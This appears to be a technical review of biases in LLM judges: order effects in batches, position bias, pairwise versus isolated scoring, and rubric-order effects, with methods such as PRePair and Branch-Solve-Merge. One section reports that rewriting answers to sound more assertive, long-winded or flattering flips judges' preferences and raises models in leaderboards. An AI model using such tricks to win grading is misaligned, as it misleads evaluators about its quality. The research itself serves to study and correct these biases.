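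Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. Part of this gap could arise even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after a strong proposal the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this effect can account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. Li and Ding fitted a model that accounts for the quality of each proposal, and still found that an acceptance lowered the chance of another one for all three judges.

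In its simplest form, the model gives the probability that the judge accepts proposal *v* as

*p* = σ(*θᵥ* + *βy* + *γf* + *u*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *θᵥ* is the proposal's quality, *y* is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, *f* is 1 for the first proposal in the batch and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the judge's leniency in that batch. For Gemini, *β* was −0.53, so a proposal with a 50% chance of being accepted after a rejection would have a 37% chance after an acceptance. For Claude, *β* was −1.06, which would lower the same proposal's chance to 26%. Claude's verdicts two and three proposals back also had an effect.

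The judge also favored the item placed first in the prompt. In a simulation based on Claude's estimates, with a batch of six equally good items, the judge accepted the first item 91% of the time and the second 42%.

Li and Ding tested the fitted models on 100 new batches per judge. They measured how often each pair of verdicts, such as a rejection and then an acceptance, occurred one, two or three places apart. Of the 36 observed frequencies, 34 fell within the models' 95% prediction intervals. The models therefore describe these three judges well on this task, but they don't explain why the verdicts depend on one another.

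A developer can choose the orders so that these effects balance out exactly. In a Williams square, each item appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once. The table compares a Williams square for four items with a simple rotation.

| Batch | Williams square | Simple rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B D C | A B C D |
| 2 | B C A D | B C D A |
| 3 | C D B A | C D A B |
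| 4 | D A C B | D A B C |

Both designs put each item in each position once. But in the rotation, B comes right after A three times and never right after C or D. If A is a strong answer that the judge usually accepts, the comparison hurts B more than it hurts C or D. In the Williams square, B comes right after A, C and D once each.

In simulations with six items, the square was at best slightly better than random shuffling. With a judge like Claude, it raised the chance of finding the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the number of batches. With a judge like Gemini, it made no detectable difference, because position had almost no effect on Gemini's judgments. The square costs no more than random shuffling, but a complete one needs as many batches as there are items.

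### Finding the best item and comparing two groups

Averaging over shuffled batches can reliably find the best item. Shuffling gives each item roughly the same mix of positions and earlier verdicts, and a better item is more likely to be accepted in any given situation, so the best item should have the highest acceptance rate after enough batches. Li and Ding prove this if the gap between the top two items is large enough compared with the influence of the previous verdict.

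Comparing two groups of items, such as the outputs of two methods, is harder. Suppose group A has two proposals with qualities of 0 and 4, and group B has two with a quality of 2 each, so both groups average 2. Ignoring order effects, the judge accepts A's proposals 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%, and B's 88% of the time. Group B looks 14 points better because the acceptance rate can't go above 100%, which limits how much A's better proposal can make up for its worse one. When most proposals are likely to be rejected, the bias reverses and the more varied group looks better.

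More batches make this worse, because they reduce the random error but not the bias. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 proposals with equal average quality but different spreads. Comparing average acceptance rates favoured the more varied group in 83.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 98.1% with 150. A test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in 18.1% of simulations with 30 batches and 54.9% with 150. A standard test based on the fitted model had a false positive rate between 3.8% and 5.5%.

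This is an error only if the developer wants to compare average quality on the model's scale, as Li and Ding do. A funder who wants to know how many proposals from each group would pass the screening should compare the acceptance rates. Isolated scoring has the same bias, because the relationship between quality and acceptance is still curved when a judge accepts or rejects each proposal in a separate call.

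A test on real data shows how much the choice can matter. Two statistical methods had each found 15 links between technical terms that the other had missed. The three judges saw the links in 160 shuffled batches and decided whether each one was meaningful. Human evaluators had earlier preferred one of the methods.

| Judge | Comparing acceptance rates | Using the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the human evaluation | Agrees with the human evaluation |
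| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees with the human evaluation |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Significantly favours the other method | Inconclusive |

Gemini accepted 86% of the links and gave the same verdict in every batch for 60% of them, so it provided little information about which method was better. However, the human evaluation is a weak reference because it comes from the paper that introduced the preferred method, and Li co-wrote that paper.

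### A position lock can look like neutrality

If a judge always answers "B", each answer wins half the time when we average over both orders. A judge that finds the answers equally good and picks at random produces the same average, so we can't use the average to distinguish the two judges. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) calls the first behaviour a position lock.

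The study used 18 dilemmas about values, not answers to be judged. Each of nine models answered every dilemma 40 times with a single letter, and the two options swapped labels in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, so it chose each option 20 times. Its average was exactly 50%, as if it had no preference between the options.

Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same under both labellings. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas when run through Anthropic's command-line program, 39% through the plain API, and 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on 100% with a small output budget and 22% with reasoning. A model with no preference would appear locked on about 34% of the dilemmas by chance, so the lower figures don't show that any lock remained.

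*BayesJudge* found a similar problem when Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of text summaries. In 908 cases, the model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. Under the cautious rule, all 795 would become ties and look like pairs of equal quality. Developers can detect this without extra calls by recording which position won in each order, as well as which answer. If one position wins far more often than the other among the conflicting pairs, the ties come largely from position bias.

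Position bias can also favour different positions in different pairs. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested a model that favoured the first answer in 30.3% of the pairs in one dataset and the second in 32.6%. Subtracting an average position bonus from every score would not have fixed these verdicts.

### Repeating only the unsettled pairs

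Many pairs don't need repeated judging, because the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore developed a method that repeats the judging only for the others. It calls the judge once in each order and stops if one answer has more votes. If the votes are tied, it calls the judge again in both orders, up to 12 rounds (24 calls).

Suppose that in the first two rounds, X wins both calls in which it comes first, and Y wins both calls in which Y comes first. The vote is 2–2, so the program runs a third round. This time X wins in both orders, which makes the vote 4–2, and the program stops after six calls.

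Stopping this early is safe if the judge always gives the same verdict in at least one of the two orders. That is likely, because in one order the position bonus and the difference in quality favor the same answer. In the example, Y has already lost a call in which it came first, so X's wins are probably the stable ones and further calls would only extend its lead. Across three unnamed models and five datasets, both orders gave mixed verdicts over 12 calls in only 0.7% to 6.3% of pairs.

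The method was as accurate as using all 24 calls for every pair, and it needed 81% fewer calls on average. The average ranged from 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair, depending on the model and task, and was highest for a model that strongly favoured the first answer. Locked pairs need the most calls because their votes stay tied through all 24.

A variant stops sooner on such pairs. It prompts the judge for its confidence and uses the replies to estimate how the votes would split. If one answer is expected to get 75% of the 24 votes, the other gets six, so the vote can't stay tied for more than six rounds and the program can stop after the seventh. This saved 87% of the calls but slightly lowered accuracy.

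Repeating calls helps only if the judge's verdicts vary. Vardasbi and colleagues used a low level of random sampling. A judge that always chooses the most probable token would normally repeat its first two verdicts, so every conflict would remain a tie. If the developer can read the judge's probabilities, averaging them over the two orders gives similar information in two calls.

It may also be possible to skip the second call for some pairs. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a judge's internal activations, recorded just before its first verdict, whether that verdict would flip. Its AUROC on new pairs ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across four small judges. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUROC of a classifier that used the judge's stated confidence, its label probabilities, its choice and the answers' lengths. Classifiers trained on JudgeBench reached an AUROC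 of 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench without further training.

The study didn't test how many calls this would save or how many flips it would miss. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges. Even when a warning is correct, it doesn't show which answer is better, because the first verdicts on pairs that flipped were right only about half the time.

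## When seeing the other answer helps the judge and when it misleads

Averaging over both orders cancels much of a judge's position bias, but the judge still reads each answer next to another one. The other answer can help by showing what a better reply would contain. It can also draw the judge's attention to a difference unrelated to the criterion, such as a more confident tone. Either effect can remain even if the verdict is the same in both orders.

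### Ordinary pairs and adversarial pairs

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues compared isolated and pairwise judging on two kinds of pairs. The ordinary set has 1,131 human judgments of first-turn answers from MT-Bench. The adversarial set has 319 pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. In one of these pairs, the instruction asks for an example of artificial intelligence. The correct answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists self-driving cars, voice assistants, medical diagnosis and fraud detection, which is more than the instruction asked for.

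The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, isolated | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, isolated | LLMBar, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better on MT-Bench when they saw both answers and better on LLMBar when they saw one at a time. The benefit of seeing one at a time on LLMBar was smaller for better judges, falling from 16.3 points for GPT-3.5 to 1.9 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o difference is six pairs out of 319, which could easily be chance.

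GPT-3.5's pairwise result is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so the polish of the wrong answers must have biased its choices. When it scored each answer separately, its result was close to 50%. Separate scoring therefore didn't help GPT-3.5 find the right answer on these pairs, but it did reduce how often the model chose the wrong one.

Jeong and colleagues compare the pairwise judge to an interviewer who hires the more fluent of two engineering candidates over the one with stronger technical skills. To look for this pattern, they asked a pairwise judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before deciding, then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it chose but gave it too little weight. Asking for an explanation first didn't reliably improve accuracy. With a standard prompt for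 step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's pairwise accuracy on LLMBar fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

Position bias may explain part of the LLMBar gap. All the published accuracies are whole multiples of 1/319, which suggests the judge compared each pair in only one order. If the better answer comes first about half the time, a preference for one position pulls accuracy towards 50%. That could lower the pairwise results of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but it can't explain a result of 36%.

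The gap also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 46.1% in isolation and 42.3% in pairs, so its gap fell from 16.3 points to 3.8.

### How much of the MT-Bench gap comes from the scores

The MT-Bench comparison puts isolated scoring at a disadvantage. The isolated judge had to score each answer with a whole number from 1 to 5, without an explanation. Equal scores counted as a tie, which was correct only if the human had also voted for a tie. The pairwise judge could choose a winner directly. GPT-4o's isolated result was almost the same as GPT-3.5's and 9.4 points below GPT-4o-mini's, which would be strange if the test mainly measured how well the judges understood the answers.

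Ties are common on such a short scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that isolated ratings cluster near the top of the scale. In that study, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters gave a strictly higher score to GPT-4's preferred answer in only 50.1% of pairs.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the judges on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, each with a winner. As on LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

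| Judge | RewardBench chat, isolated | RewardBench chat, pairwise | Gap | Gap on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | 88.5% | 95.8% | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 3.6 | 17.1 |

GPT-4o's gap fell from 17.1 points to 3.6 (13 pairs). The scoring method changed, but the test set was also easier, which leaves less room for a gap. However, Wang and colleagues found almost the same gap for GPT-4o on MT-Bench itself, 3.7 points, when they used averaged scores and only pairs on which the human votes agreed. So most of the 17-point gap probably comes from coarse scores and the treatment of ties.

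The remaining gap may be partly an order effect. RewardBench stores the preferred answer first, so if the test kept that order, any preference for the first slot would have raised the pairwise results. LLMBar also has 100 ordinary pairs, where the two methods were nearly equal with averaged scores. GPT-4o got 96 right in isolation and 97 in pairs, GPT-3.5 got 81 and 82, and GPT-4o-mini got 91 and 87.

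### What the second answer adds

A second answer can also help in ways other than breaking ties. *MENLO* (2025) tests how well judges grade whether answers sound natural to native speakers in 47 languages. The judge uses a detailed rubric to grade each answer from 1 to 5, seeing either one answer at a time or both in random order. Seeing both raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by up to 18.0 points. It also raised agreement between individual grades and human grades by up to 12.4 points on Macro-F1, which gives each grade equal weight. Both formats used the same five grades and allowed ties, so the second answer seems to have helped the judge apply the scale. Adding three graded examples to the single-answer prompt didn't help as much.

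In Landesberg's GPT-5 test, too, seeing both answers seems to have improved the judge's verdicts, as well as letting it reach a verdict on more pairs. The pairwise judge agreed with the reference on 81.1% of the pairs where it named a winner, while isolated scores agreed on 75.2% of the pairs where they differed. The isolated scores differed on only about 40% of pairs, which were probably the easier ones, so this comparison should have favoured isolated scoring.

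A stronger judge can be better than a weaker one at comparing answers but worse at scoring them. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, on descriptions from a reinforcement-learning task in which later rewards gave a known ranking. Flash ranked groups of descriptions 1.4 points more accurately than Flash-Lite but scored them 1.8 points less accurately. Flash gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied when scored, compared with 2.7% when ranked.

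*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scoring replies one at a time and judging them together, even though many judges gave every reply the same score when scoring individually and so produced no useful ranking.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), the judges had to decide which of two conversations was more successful. On pairs with a clear difference, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 94.3% of the time when it scored each transcript alone, but only 55.0% of the time when it saw both. It tended to pick whichever conversation came first, and a judge with such a strong position bias can't make use of the extra context.

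### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant traits influence a judge more when it compares two answers than when it scores one alone. They tested three such traits, which they call distractor features: assertiveness, prolixity (long-winded, complex language) and sycophancy (flattery). Four open-weight models acted as judges.

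In the MT-Bench test, the judge first chose between two answers. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the traits, and the judge compared the pair again. o3-mini had instructions to keep all the facts and numbers, including the wrong ones. For example, one answer to a puzzle about bus passengers stated that 15 people got on, and the rewritten version added that this was "indisputable". A flip means that the judge preferred the rewritten answer after rejecting the original.

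| Judge | Flips, isolated scoring | Flips, pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared answers in pairs and in about 9% when it judged them one at a time. Position bias can't explain the difference, because Tripathi and colleagues ran each pairwise comparison in both orders and combined the probabilities. The three traits had nearly the same effect on average.

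On MT-Bench, unlike on LLMBar, the larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones, possibly because an LLMBar pair contains a clear violation of the instruction, which a capable judge can use to reject the wrong answer. Two MT-Bench answers may be so close in quality that the judge chooses by tone.

Some of these flips may not be errors. The original answers came from six models, including weak ones such as Alpaca-13B, and o3-mini may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. A neutral rewrite by o3-mini would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone, but the paper doesn't report one. But clearer answers don't explain why the same rewrites affected the two methods so differently.

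The difference also appears in leaderboards. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six models by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses, and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the ranking with pairwise judging, but the shifts were smaller with isolated scores.

An unedited answer in the prompt can also change which of two other answers a judge prefers. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama-3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one and checked whether the order of the other two reversed. When the replaced answer came last, the order reversed in 7.1% of cases with the 70B model and 10.5% with the 8B model. When it came first, the figures were 13.5% and 17.0%. Pairwise verdicts also produced cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and A doesn't beat C, in 7.6% and 10.8% of cases. Neither reversals nor cycles can occur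 when each answer is scored alone and the stored scores are compared.

### Do coarse scores hide the same bias?

An isolated judge might be as biased toward a confident tone as a pairwise judge, but score on a scale too coarse to show it. In the toy model, suppose the rewrite adds a bonus *t* to the perceived quality of the losing answer. The pairwise preference flips whenever the original quality gap is smaller than *t*, which happens in 35% of pairs if *t* is about 0.45.

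An isolated judge that perceives the same qualities and the same bonus, but rounds its scores to steps of 0.6, would never flip. The losing answer starts at least one step behind and must finish at least one step ahead, so its score has to rise by two steps. A bonus smaller than one step can raise a rounded score by at most one. Some wins would become ties, but the test counts a flip only when the judge prefers the rewritten answer. A judge can therefore have a low flip rate and still be strongly biased.

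The scores in this test seem to have been coarse. Tripathi and colleagues describe them as probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie exactly. But in a second experiment, two answers of equal quality received identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, which suggests that the scores were rounded at some point.

That experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. Both answers in a pair followed all three instructions, but one also had a distractor feature. The judges were asked to assess only the formatting, so the correct result was a tie. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases and otherwise tended to favour the answer with the distractor.

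A judge that gives every answer a 7 would also pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues also tested answers of different quality. One answer followed all three instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them. Without distractors, both methods usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the worse answer became more assertive, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply, mostly when that answer broke one or two instructions, but accuracy barely changed when the judge scored each answer alone.

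Coarse scores can't produce this result on their own. If the assertive tone made the worse answer seem better overall, rounding could turn that wrong order into a tie, but never into a win for the better answer. So the judges must have scored the better answer higher in isolation on some pairs that they got wrong in pairwise comparison. On those pairs, they gave tone less weight relative to formatting when they saw one answer at a time. This is the best evidence that isolation reduces the bias itself, although it covers only two judges, one distractor and a criterion that a program can check.

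The speech judges in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* provide evidence for both explanations. The pairwise judges heard each pair in both orders, and the results count a tie as half a win. In one experiment, two clips expressed the same meaning, one with a long original sentence and the other with a simplified version. The pairwise judges preferred the longer sentence 71% of the time. Human listeners preferred it 55% of the time, which was not distinguishable from chance. Scores given to each clip alone showed no consistent preference. Length alone didn't cause the effect, because the judges didn't favour a short clip padded with silence or repeated speech.

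In some cases, isolated scores clearly missed a difference that the same judge reacted to in pairs. UniSRM, a judge trained to rate speech from 1 to 5, gave nearly the same isolated score to a clip after a second of silence was added at each end. In pairs, it preferred the padded clip only 6.9% of the time. SpeechJudge-BTRM returns a continuous number, so rounding can't hide a small difference, but it also scored a louder clip no higher in isolation. It can't compare pairs, so we don't know whether it would have favoured the louder clip in one.

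Some irrelevant traits still affect scores when a judge sees one answer at a time. In that setting, the speaker's emotion changed the scores of four of the five judges tested on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored happy and angry recordings higher than neutral ones, while other judges often scored angry recordings lower.

### PRePair: separate critiques and a joint decision

Jeong and colleagues designed PRePair to keep the benefit of comparison while reducing the pull of superficial differences. It works in three steps:

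1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer and writes a short critique that identifies any serious drawbacks.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for the second answer.
3. A final prompt presents both critiques, and the judge picks a winner.

Suppose the instruction is to compute the derivative of 2*x*² + 5*x*. One answer is a friendly full sentence that gives 2*x* + 5, and the other is just "4*x* + 5". In the critiques, the friendly answer's derivative is marked wrong, while the short answer is marked as correct and following the instruction. These critiques give a clear reason to choose the short answer in the final call.

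The table shows the results on the adversarial LLMBar pairs. In the ablation, which removes the method's main component, the judge writes the two critiques in one call that shows both answers.

| Judge | Pairwise | Both critiques in one call | PRePair | Isolated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% | not tested |
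| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

PRePair helped the weaker judges most and brought them to about the same accuracy as isolated scoring. GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. The paper's headline gain of 24.48% is the average relative gain across six judges, including Llama-3.1-8B. The five judges in the table gained an average of 8.9 percentage points. The table leaves out Llama because the paper gives two different figures for its pairwise accuracy, 48.6% and 61.4%, and the gain depends heavily on which is right.

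The ablation suggests that the critiques have to be written separately. GPT-3.5 gained only 1.6 points when it wrote both in one call, compared with 18.2 with PRePair. For GPT-4o-mini, the gains were 0.6 and 10.0 points. But in the printed prompts, PRePair's final call on LLMBar includes the original answers along with the critiques, while the ablation's final call includes only the critiques. If the experiment used the prompts as printed, seeing the answers again may explain part of the difference.

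On MT-Bench, PRePair kept most of the advantage of pairwise judging. Compared with pairwise judging, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o changed by less than one point, while GPT-4 fell by 2.6 points and GPT-4o-mini by 3.1. All four models still did better with PRePair than when they scored each answer alone in whole numbers, but the RewardBench test showed that such scoring is a weak baseline.

Order can still affect PRePair's verdict because the final prompt has to list one critique before the other and, on LLMBar, one answer before the other too. The prompt includes an instruction not to let order affect the decision, but pairwise prompts often include this instruction, and judges still change their verdicts when the order is swapped.

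Jeong and colleagues report PRePair's accuracy but no flip rate, so its position bias is unmeasured. The critiques might reduce the bias by making the difference between the answers clearer. In the toy model, the slot bonus can decide the verdict for fewer pairs when the perceived gap *d* is larger. A developer can test this by rerunning only the final step with the critiques swapped.

### Splitting the judgment by criterion

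An earlier method, Branch-Solve-Merge, divides the work by criterion instead of by answer (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023, *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*). The judge first reads only the question and lists criteria for a good answer, which might include relevance and clarity for a travel article about Hawaii. Then, in a separate call for each criterion, it reads both answers and scores each on that criterion. Finally, a program adds up the scores, or another call combines them into a verdict.

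Every scoring call still contains both answers, so their order can affect every score. The method therefore runs in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. The table shows the flip rate, which Saha and colleagues call position bias, for Llama-2-70B on MT-Bench's writing questions.

| Method | Flip rate | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Name a winner directly | 51.7% | 43% |
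| Score both answers in one call | 30.0% | 45% |
| List criteria, then apply them all in one call | 43.0% | 43% |
| Majority over several samples | 35.7% | 52% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 17.3% | 55% |

Branch-Solve-Merge lowered the flip rate by 34 points compared with naming a winner directly. But asking for two scores instead of a winner already lowered it by 22 points, perhaps partly because equal scores in both orders count as a stable tie. Branch-Solve-Merge also uses scores, so the drop from 30.0% to 17.3% is a fairer estimate of what splitting by criterion adds. Extra computation doesn't explain the whole improvement either, because the majority vote used as many samples as there were criteria.

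GPT-4's flip rate on the same questions barely changed, from 17.3% without the method to 17.0% with it, although its agreement with humans rose from 59% to 62%. A simple explanation would be that adding up several scores cancels errors that vary between criteria, but not a bonus for one answer position that appears in every call. GPT-4's remaining bias may have been a bonus of this kind, but the experiment didn't test that.

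Splitting by criterion can also limit a distractor's influence. If length is one of five criteria, it should affect only one score. Saha and colleagues measured how often the judge failed to prefer the shorter answer when humans did. On the writing questions, splitting lowered this rate from 54.9% to 39.1% for Llama-2-70B, but only from 39.1% to 36.8% for GPT-4.

Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write criteria for what an answer to each LLMBar instruction should do, then compare the answers in pairs. Its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, almost the same as with PRePair, which has the judge critique each answer separately. Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 58.3%.

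### Hybrids from 2026

*CriterAlign* (2026) has a judge compare two programs criterion by criterion. The judge writes the criteria after reading the task, both programs and any available results from running them. If a criterion ends in a tie, the method can split it into narrower ones and judge those. It also swaps the order of the programs and filters the criteria by how consistent their verdicts are, before a final judge combines the results. This catches order effects earlier than Branch-Solve-Merge, which checks only the overall verdict, so one unstable criterion doesn't have to turn the whole comparison into a tie.

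*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) includes a method called pointwise lock, which is similar to PRePair but stricter. The judge assesses each answer in a separate call, then makes the final decision seeing only the two assessments, not the question or the answers. An answer's confident tone can therefore influence the decision only through its assessment. But the judge also can't go back to check details it missed, or notice that it applied different standards in the two assessments. The paper concludes that freezing the evidence before the decision makes judging worse, which is a reason to keep the original answers available in the final step.

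Comparison can also happen during training instead of during judging. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains a judge partly on pairs of responses to the same query that differ only in whether they satisfy the criterion. Training on these pairs teaches the judge which difference matters without encouraging it to rely on tone or length. The trained judge then evaluates one response at a time. J1's isolated judge also learned from pairs, but its prompts never contained both answers, even during training.

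## What still shifts a score when an answer is judged alone

A prompt for isolated scoring contains only one answer, but its instructions often include lists. A rubric lists the possible scores and describes each one. A longer prompt may also list criteria, such as coherence and relevance, and some prompts add a reference answer or a record of earlier reviews. As long as every candidate gets the same instructions, the order of the candidates can't affect the ranking, but changing the instructions can change the scores and sometimes the winner.

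### The order of the scores in a rubric

Picking a score from a rubric resembles answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues tested whether judges favour options at certain positions in the list. Six open-weight judges rated stories, news summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Each judge rated every text ten times, using the five rotations of the list 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored the order would pick each position 20% of the time, even if it gave most texts a 4.

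| Judge | Picks the first option listed | Picks the last option listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On the news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first. Each judge favoured the same end of the list on all four datasets, so the direction depends mainly on the model. Model size doesn't predict the strength of the preference, because the larger GPT-OSS model had almost no preference and the larger Gemma model had the strongest.

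A finer scale can make this bias worse, although it gives a judge more options for separating close answers. For five of the six judges, the preference was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. On a measure from 0 (no preference) to 1, Gemma-3-27B's preference rose from 0.11 with five options to 0.22 with nine.

A judge's preference for one end of the list of scores can create or break a tie between two answers, but it can't reverse their order unless the preference differs between them. Suppose a judge could give answer X either a 3 or a 4, but would always give answer Y a 3. If the judge favours scores that come later in the list, X may get a 4 and win when the scores run from 1 to 5, but get a 3 and tie when they run from 5 to 1.

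Xu and colleagues checked how often the winner among four candidates per prompt changed when they averaged scores over the ten orders instead of over ten runs of the usual order. The top candidate differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no average preference, it differed on 21% to 38%.

Some of these changes probably come from ties. The judges always output the most probable token, so ten runs of one order gave nearly the same whole number each time, and candidates could easily tie for the top score. Averaging over different orders separates these candidates.

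### How much a few different orders repair

Averaging over rubric orders mainly helps strongly biased judges. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS-20B on news summaries, where the correlation with human ratings rose by 0.083. A developer doesn't need all ten orders to get most of the benefit.

| Scores averaged | Share of the ten-order gain |
|---|---|
| Ten runs of the same order | 8% |
| Three different orders | 70% |
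| Five different orders | 87% |

The orders don't have to be exactly balanced either. Ten random orders did about as well as the ten rotations. The rotations were detectably better in only two of 12 comparisons, by at most 0.015.

Changing the wording helped less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options left the preference at 99% of its original strength, and asking for step-by-step reasoning left it at 92%. Rewriting the list as prose increased it by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, was the most effective change and reduced the preference by about a third. The preference remained detectable in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset.

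### Labels and the direction of the scale

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how many individual scores change when the rubric is presented differently. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 20% to 46% of them, depending on the judge and dataset. Keeping the order but replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 52%. They did not compare these figures with how many scores change when the same prompt is run again, so noise may explain some of the changes.

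Accuracy checks would miss most of these shifts, as they do when batches change. When the list was reversed, Qwen3-8B changed 46% of its scores on one dataset, but their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.51 to 0.52.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the rubric's scale so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. A program converted the scores back to the usual scale. To account for noise, they also ran the usual rubric twice. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when the usual rubric was repeated, but only 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%.

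Agreement was lower after the reversal than after plain repetition in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than two percentage points in 30 of them. The reversal attached each description to a different number, so if the numbers stayed in their usual order, the descriptions also changed places in the list. The test may therefore combine the effects of the numbers and list position.

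Averaging the scores from both directions raised accuracy in 17 of 21 tests that compared the scores of two answers. On RewardBench, the four open-weight judges gained 2.5 to 3.3 points. Averaging also breaks ties, so the gain doesn't come only from removing a preference for certain numbers.

### The order of several criteria

When one prompt asks for several scores, the order of the criteria can also shift them. Xu and colleagues had the same six judges rate stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all the criteria for a text in one call, and rotated the list of criteria. They found that a criterion's score depended on its place in the list in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

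The gap between a criterion's average scores in its most and least favourable positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 for one criterion. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its usual average when that criterion came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

Averaging scores over different orders of the criteria improved agreement with human ratings in six of 12 tests, compared with repeating one order the same number of times. Random orders again did about as well as balanced ones. A developer can also remove the effect of criteria order by asking about each criterion in a separate call.

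### One call per criterion or all criteria at once

Zhang, Li and colleagues compared these two options in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026). In both, the judge saw only one answer. The batch here was the set of criteria for that answer, whereas the batches discussed earlier contained many different items to grade.

The answers came from two small models that were learning to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of criteria, and a judge, either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, decided whether the answer met each one. Two answering models, two judges and two subjects made eight settings. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger LLMs.

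Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings and made the verdicts less repeatable in seven. The smaller judge became more lenient, returning "true" more often at every position in the list. This increase was much larger for criteria near the beginning and middle than for those near the end. The changes were much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B.

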